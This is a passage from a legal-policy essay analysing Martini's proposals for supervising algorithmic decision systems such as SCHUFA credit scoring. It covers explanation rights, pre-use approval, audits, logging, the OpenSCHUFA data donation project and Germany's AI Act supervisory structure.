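Martini's position still holds if one accepts that a bank may have to give up a system it cannot explain. In credit scoring, the bank would often lose little. The common methods that Linhart mentions, linear and logistic regression, multiply each feature by a fixed weight and add up the results. Logistic regression then converts the sum into a probability. Anyone who has the formula can see how much each feature contributed.

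Linhart was also more hopeful about neural networks than the experts had been in 2018. One technique, SHAP, estimates how far each feature pushed a particular result up or down. A counterfactual explanation tells the applicant what would have changed the result, for example that she would have got the loan with a higher income. Neither reveals the network's internal weights, which are the core of the trade secret. Linhart concluded that secrecy and clarity often go together, because the details a company most wants to hide would mean nothing to a layperson. She thought counterfactuals probably did not satisfy the wording of the GDPR, because they do not describe the system's logic, but suggested that courts might accept them in view of the regulation's purpose. The Court's remark in Dun & Bradstreet about different data also points towards accepting them.

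However, some explanations are clear because they leave things out. Linhart considers decision trees, which imitate a network as a simple flow chart, ideal for informing the person affected but too imprecise for an authority that wants to check the system. An applicant could therefore receive a clear explanation that does not match what the software did, which seems unlikely to meet the Court's demand for the principles actually applied.

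Martini largely shared Busch's worry that people would ignore notices. He wrote in 2017 that people usually choose convenience over privacy, citing an experiment with 3,000 students on the question "Pizza over privacy?" His symbols were meant to address this. According to his footnotes, Schweighofer, Sorge and their co-authors agreed with him on a wider labelling duty but were critical about what the label should contain. A "high sensitivity" symbol is easy to read but does not tell people what to do next. The worry about ignored notices applies less to the reasons given for a decision, because someone who has just been refused a loan has more cause to read than someone clicking through a website.

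Explanations may not help even people who read them closely. Wischmeyer questioned how effective a right to explanation would be, and Linhart cites him when she argues that detailed technical information is of little use to the people affected. Janal calls the existing disclosure duties a paper tiger. Outsiders can hardly tell whether a company has described its parameters and their weights truthfully, so she thinks such duties achieve nothing unless authorities can check the information. She also warns that people may use what they learn to manipulate a score. These objections count against relying on transparency alone, but Martini also wanted official checks.

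Janal argues that information counts as a trade secret only if it has positive value, as know-how does. On this view, a company could not use trade secret law to hide that its software works badly or breaks the law. She acknowledges that other lawyers disagree and that the EU Court of Justice had not yet settled the question. If she is right, Martini's exception for trade secrets would cover an agency's formula but not its knowledge that the formula is unreliable.

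### The dispute over reasonable inferences

In a 2019 article, Wachter and Mittelstadt argued that data protection law focuses too much on the data put into a system and too little on the conclusions drawn from them. They wanted to go further than requiring explanations and proposed a right to reasonable inferences. A company would have to explain why it needs certain data for a conclusion, why the conclusion matters for the decision, and whether its methods are reliable. People could challenge conclusions that are unverifiable or especially prone to error.

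Martini agreed that the law should pay attention to the conclusions drawn about people. For example, a website may take slow mouse movements as a sign of a dissatisfied customer when the person is simply tired or has an old computer. But he opposed giving individuals a right over such conclusions. He argued that German law protects people's freedom to present themselves as they wish, but does not entitle them to be seen that way by others. Nor can people force someone to retract a damaging opinion, although they may be able to stop that person from repeating it. He regarded a profile as such an opinion, so he thought arguing about it in court would achieve nothing. He also thought the right would interfere with companies' secrets and their freedom to decide.

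He wanted the supervisory authority to check whether a model's assumptions are valid. This makes good sense for statistical errors. If an agency gives a thousand people a 90 per cent chance of repaying and only 700 repay, an authority with access to the records can see that the model is wrong, but none of those people can tell from their own score.

The comparison with opinions is less persuasive. Unlike a credit score, a person's opinion of a neighbour rarely decides whether the neighbour gets a flat. A score is also a forecast that can prove wrong. The authority also lacks some of the relevant facts. Only the customer knows that she was tired, and only the applicant may know that the agency has misread a gap in her income. Since the SCHUFA judgment, Article 22 lets the applicant contest a score on which the bank has relied heavily, and the Dun & Bradstreet judgment entitles her to some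 of the information she needs. Wachter and Mittelstadt had wanted agencies to justify their conclusions before using them, but she still cannot insist on this.

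## Testing, audits and the choice of supervisor

Martini did not want rejected loan applicants to dispute the assumptions behind a credit score in court, so someone else has to check them. He proposed a series of checks on sensitive software, some by the operator and others by the state, starting before the software is used and continuing for as long as it runs. A credit agency's scoring formula is a good example, because Martini thought official supervision especially important for scoring software.

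### Approval before use

In 2017 Martini called for an "Algorithmen-TÜV", a test that software would have to pass before its first use. Inspectors would read the code of software that follows fixed rules and check that it uses its data correctly. With learning software, they would also check whether the training had followed official standards. The test would in principle be compulsory for public authorities. Companies would need it only for especially sensitive uses, or where their software could do serious harm.

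Two years later Martini was more sceptical of official approval. He wrote that it creates a lot of bureaucracy for companies, can hold back the economy and usually goes too far. He still thought it could be appropriate for three kinds of software. The first was software that authorities use to allocate university places, welfare benefits or subsidies. The second was software that could seriously harm people's rights, and above all their health, such as that in care robots. The third was software with a considerable effect on elections or public debate.

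For companies this was a smaller change than it sounds, since Martini had never wanted all their software tested. For public authorities, he replaced a general rule with a list of cases. It became less clear which requirements would apply to the credit agency. In 2017 its formula would probably have counted as especially sensitive and needed approval, but in 2019 he suggested certification or an external audit for the highest risk class.

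Martini had already pointed out in 2017 that any test before use can become outdated, because software changes like a chameleon, either through updates or because it keeps learning. A formula that passes in January may treat people differently by June. Lawsuits have the same problem, because a court may take two years to rule, and by then the version in dispute may no longer exist.

In Martini's view, Germany could not have introduced a general approval procedure alone, because the GDPR conclusively settles when companies may process personal data. He thought a national approval rule would need another purpose, such as protecting health. The AI Act mostly does not require official approval. Providers of most of the high-risk systems it lists, including credit scoring systems, check their own compliance. This self-assessment is consistent with Martini's later doubts about approval but is weaker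 than the outside check he suggested for his highest class.

### Checks by the operator

The GDPR requires companies to assess the impact of risky data processing in advance. Martini read this as meaning that the assessment need only cover the consequences for data protection, and not, for example, those for people's property or physical safety. He wanted a broader assessment and a public register of the results.

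The operator would then have to run a risk management system to track whether the predicted dangers had materialised and respond to them. If the scoring software showed signs of error, the system could pass the case to a human. Larger operators would also have to name a risk manager who knows statistics, mathematics and computer science. Martini modelled this role on the actuary in an insurance company. The risk manager would look for errors, report them within the company and press for corrections, and might be personally liable. But risk managers work for the company whose mistakes they are meant to find, so Martini also insisted on effective outside checks.

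The AI Act also requires risk management for high-risk systems, although it does not make companies appoint a risk manager of this kind. Risk management requirements were already common in product safety law, so the resemblance is weak evidence of Martini's influence.

Control algorithms use largely the same statistical methods as the software whose results they check. They work out which factors count most and whether the software makes decisions as its operator claims. Martini gave the example of software that rates employees and learns that long working hours go with "outstanding" performance. This puts women at a disadvantage, because they work part-time more often. The code would contain no rule about women, but a control algorithm could detect that few women get the top rating.

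A bias test cannot show whether an employer has a good reason to reward long hours, which is a legal question. It also requires data on which employees are women. A credit agency that does not record ethnic origin cannot easily find out whether its formula disadvantages an ethnic group. The AI Act therefore lets providers of high-risk systems use such sensitive data, under strict conditions, to detect and correct bias.

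### Missing logs and the burden of proof

Reconstructing a decision months later requires a record of what the software did. The register that the GDPR requires contains only basic information, such as the purpose of the processing. In 2017 Martini wanted operators to log the program's steps, its decision criteria and anything it had learned. Because of the cost, he asked for hardship exceptions.

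In 2019 Martini offered an alternative for all but the most sensitive uses. Operators could decide how much to log, but they would bear the risk if they logged too little. A rejected applicant would first have to present some evidence of discrimination, as under the stepped burden of proof Martini had proposed in 2017. A credit agency that lacked adequate logs and could not clear itself would then lose, even if the court never found out what had happened.

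Martini expected companies to keep the best logs where they feared the most expensive claims. This is a weakness in credit scoring, because a single refused loan rarely leads to high damages, and a credit agency might prefer to lose the occasional lawsuit than keep good logs. A strict duty to keep logs would therefore work better for credit scoring, which would probably count as highly sensitive. Martini thought the applicant could get her initial evidence from tests of the software.

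The AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically, and companies must generally keep the logs for at least six months. That may not be long enough for someone who takes time to find a lawyer. The Act has no rule on the burden of proof. The European Commission proposed one in 2022 in its draft AI Liability Directive, which would have let courts presume that a company had breached its duty of care if it disobeyed an order to hand over evidence. The Commission withdrew the draft in 2025. The EU's new Product Liability Directive contains a similar presumption for defective products, including software, but it covers injuries, damaged property and lost data, not refused loans.

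### OpenSCHUFA and the limits of testing from outside

In spring 2018, AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decisions, and the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany asked people to donate their SCHUFA credit reports. More than 3,000 people did, according to AlgorithmWatch's *SCHUFA, a black box*, and journalists from Spiegel Online and Bayerischer Rundfunk analysed roughly 2,000 of the reports. They found that some people had rather poor ratings even though SCHUFA had no negative information about them, such as unpaid debts. In one case, an older and a newer version of the formula produced scores that differed by up to 10 per cent, and some of SCHUFA's clients still used the older version.

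The journalists behind OpenSCHUFA stressed that their data were not representative. Martini thought the project had soon reached its limits because its data were too few and not varied enough. He took this as evidence that outsiders can hardly prove that a scoring formula disadvantages a group.

The way the reports were collected was probably a bigger problem than their small number. Donors chose to take part, and people who distrust their score have more reason to do so. SCHUFA says it holds data on about 68 million people, according to vzbv's *Der neue SCHUFA-Score* (2026), but a statistician could learn a good deal from even 2,000 randomly chosen reports. To detect discrimination, testers also need enough people inside and outside a group who are otherwise alike. Once the GDPR applied in May 2018, SCHUFA gave people much less data, so the Open Knowledge Foundation Germany could not use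 later donations. SCHUFA has since introduced a new score, but in June 2026 vzbv was still reporting complaints about its transparency.

Martini wanted supervisors to have access to the source code, the data, the learning mechanisms and the results, so that they would not have to rely on volunteers. Operators would also have to provide a technical interface for testing the version in actual use at any time. Otherwise a company could show inspectors one version and use another on its customers. In especially sensitive areas he considered automatic real-time monitoring, which the United States introduced for its capital markets in November 2018. Confidential court proceedings, in which judges see secret material but the other side does not, would protect trade secrets.

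Even full access may not produce a clear answer. Martini reports that Schweighofer, Sorge and their co-authors warned in a 2018 study that a test result may show a real fault or only an apparent one. They also found that testing lacked common legal and technical standards. If testers enter two invented applicants who differ only in sex and get different scores, the cause may be discrimination or a change to the software between the two queries. Without an agreed procedure, the agency can always dispute the result.

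### Who may demand a test

Martini used these objections to argue against giving consumer associations direct access to the interface. He also feared that their tests could expose trade secrets or make a system slow or unstable. But official tests can also produce phantom results, and the authorities had no agreed standards. The two objections from the 2018 study are therefore better reasons for developing standards than for excluding associations. His trade-secrets argument is stronger, because officials have a statutory duty of confidentiality.

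Instead of direct access, Martini proposed letting authorised associations force the authority to carry out a test. He compared this to the procedure by which crime victims can ask a court to make prosecutors bring charges. An association would have to present evidence suggesting that the software broke the law. It would also have to show that it could not otherwise properly use its right to sue.

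The first condition is awkward because an association may need a test to find such evidence. Projects like OpenSCHUFA could help. The reports donated to it were too weak to prove discrimination, but a pattern of unexplained poor ratings might be enough to make an authority investigate. Donated data could therefore be more useful under Martini's proposal than his remarks about the project suggest.

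Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, a former judge at the Federal Constitutional Court, gives a reason for wider access. In the preface to *Recht im Sog der digitalen Transformation* (2022), he argues that people cannot rely on state bodies alone to protect their interests, and that civil society needs secure opportunities to take part. His point is general and not aimed at Martini, who himself warned against restricting public scrutiny too much. But it does show a weakness in Martini's proposal, which gives the association no way to check for itself if the authority has too few staff or tests badly.

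The AI Act gives associations fewer powers than Martini wanted. They can complain to the supervisory authority but cannot force it to run tests. Only public bodies that protect fundamental rights can ask for a test of a high-risk system, and only if the documentation is insufficient. The Act gives supervisors access to documents and training data, remotely if appropriate, and to source code under stricter conditions, but it does not require a permanent interface to the live system.

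### Repeated audits and a code with fines

A certificate issued before first use goes out of date as quickly as an official approval, so Martini preferred audits throughout a system's life. Accredited private bodies could carry them out, as they already do for organic farming. An auditor might check whether face recognition software meets a privacy standard written for that technology. The state would first have to define quality requirements for algorithms, data or training, so the lack of agreed standards is a problem for audits too. Private auditors may also have a conflict of interest if the company chooses and pays them, because being lenient could help them get next year's contract.

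Martini's proposed code of conduct would put pressure on companies through publicity. He thought earlier codes were too vague, carried no penalties and often just repeated the law. He also doubted that codes have much effect on programmers' ethical decisions, citing McNamara, Smith and colleagues (2018).

His 2019 report includes draft wording for the yearly "comply or explain" declaration. Providers would have to keep the declaration on their website, and the authority could fine them if it proved false. Suppose the code recommends that credit agencies check their formula for discrimination every year. An agency that checks only every three years would avoid a fine if it said so and gave a reason, but would risk one if it claimed to check every year and an inspector found otherwise. Enforcing the code therefore depends on official access to company records. The draft includes no fine for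 a company that publishes nothing, although Martini had wanted one in 2017.

In company law, investors who dislike a declaration can sell their shares. People looking for a flat cannot choose which credit agency the landlord consults, so bad publicity would put less pressure on SCHUFA than on a company whose customers can leave.

The Data Ethics Commission suggested something very similar in October 2019. It considered a legal duty for operators to declare whether they follow an "Algorithmic Accountability Code", also on the principle of "comply or explain". An independent commission would write the code. In 2018, Busch had already credited Martini with a similar idea, so this is one of the likelier cases of Martini's influence on the Data Ethics Commission. The AI Act did not adopt the model and only encourages voluntary codes for systems that are not high-risk.

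### One authority or a support unit

In 2019 several authorities each supervised some of the software that concerned Martini. They included the cartel office, the financial regulator BaFin, the states' media authorities, the Federal Anti-Discrimination Agency and the data protection authorities. He concluded that a single federal authority was neither sensible nor realistic, though he saw the attraction of building up technical knowledge in one place.

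One reason was that the data protection authorities knew too little about equal treatment law, and the Anti-Discrimination Agency knew too little about data protection. BaFin perhaps had the most experience with algorithms, because it supervises automated trading, but its job is to protect the trading system, not people's privacy. The constitution was another obstacle because it generally leaves the states to enforce federal laws. EU law also requires member states to keep independent data protection authorities, so Germany could not simply transfer their work to a new body.

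The constitutional obstacle is less serious for private companies. Martini conceded in a footnote that the federal government could make its own data protection commissioner responsible for supervising them. The Datenethikkommission recommended considering a single federal data protection authority for the private sector if the existing authorities did not coordinate better.

Martini's alternative was a federal support unit, modelled partly on the Federal Office for Information Security. It would help the existing authorities prepare their decisions, lend them teams of testers and turn legal requirements into technical standards. Germany could have set it up at once, without changing the GDPR. He also considered a private company, which might find it easier to recruit experts, but worried about giving it access to trade secrets.

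A support unit can investigate but leaves the decision to other bodies, which may lack the necessary powers. For example, if the unit found that a scoring formula disadvantaged women, it could inform the Anti-Discrimination Agency, but that agency can only advise and mediate, not impose fines.

Schweighofer, Sorge and their co-authors had suggested either an agency for algorithmic decision-making systems or a project-based arrangement. Martini cited their agency once as an example of a new authority and again as similar to his support unit, so his account leaves its powers unclear. The Data Ethics Commission's proposal was closer to his: a national competence centre that would give the existing authorities technical and regulatory help. Martini was a member and had published the same basic idea five months earlier, so he may well have contributed to the proposal. But the idea did not begin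 with him. He noted himself that the government's Advisory Council for Consumer Affairs had proposed a similar "digital agency" in 2016.

Germany then chose a more centralised structure for the AI Act. The Bundestag planned to debate and vote on the government's bill on 11 June 2026 (Hausding, *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz*, 2026). The next day the broadcaster ntv reported that the law had passed (*Bundesnetzagentur wird zentrale Aufsichtsbehörde für Künstliche Intelligenz in Deutschland*, 2026). The law makes the Federal Network Agency, which also regulates energy and telecommunications, the central contact point and supervisor for AI. The agency said in a press release that it took on its new role in July (*Bundesnetzagentur übernimmt zentrale Rolle bei der Umsetzung der KI-Verordnung*, 2026).

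This avoids Martini's objections more than it refutes them. Germany used an existing authority, and the AI Act created new tasks, so nobody had to take work away from the data protection authorities. His point about expertise still matters. Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) reports that the association of Germany's TÜV inspection bodies welcomed the central structure but called for effective supervision to be developed quickly. The association also wanted quick procedures for authorising testing bodies, and its members have a commercial interest in those procedures.

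Credit scoring still has more than one supervisor. The data protection authorities remain responsible for applying the GDPR, as interpreted in the EU Court of Justice's rulings on scoring. The AI Act generally puts financial regulators in charge of the AI that banks use in their financial services, although member states can choose another authority. A rejected applicant may therefore have to complain to one authority about the score and to another about the bank's software. To this extent, Martini was right to expect that specialised authorities would continue to share the work.
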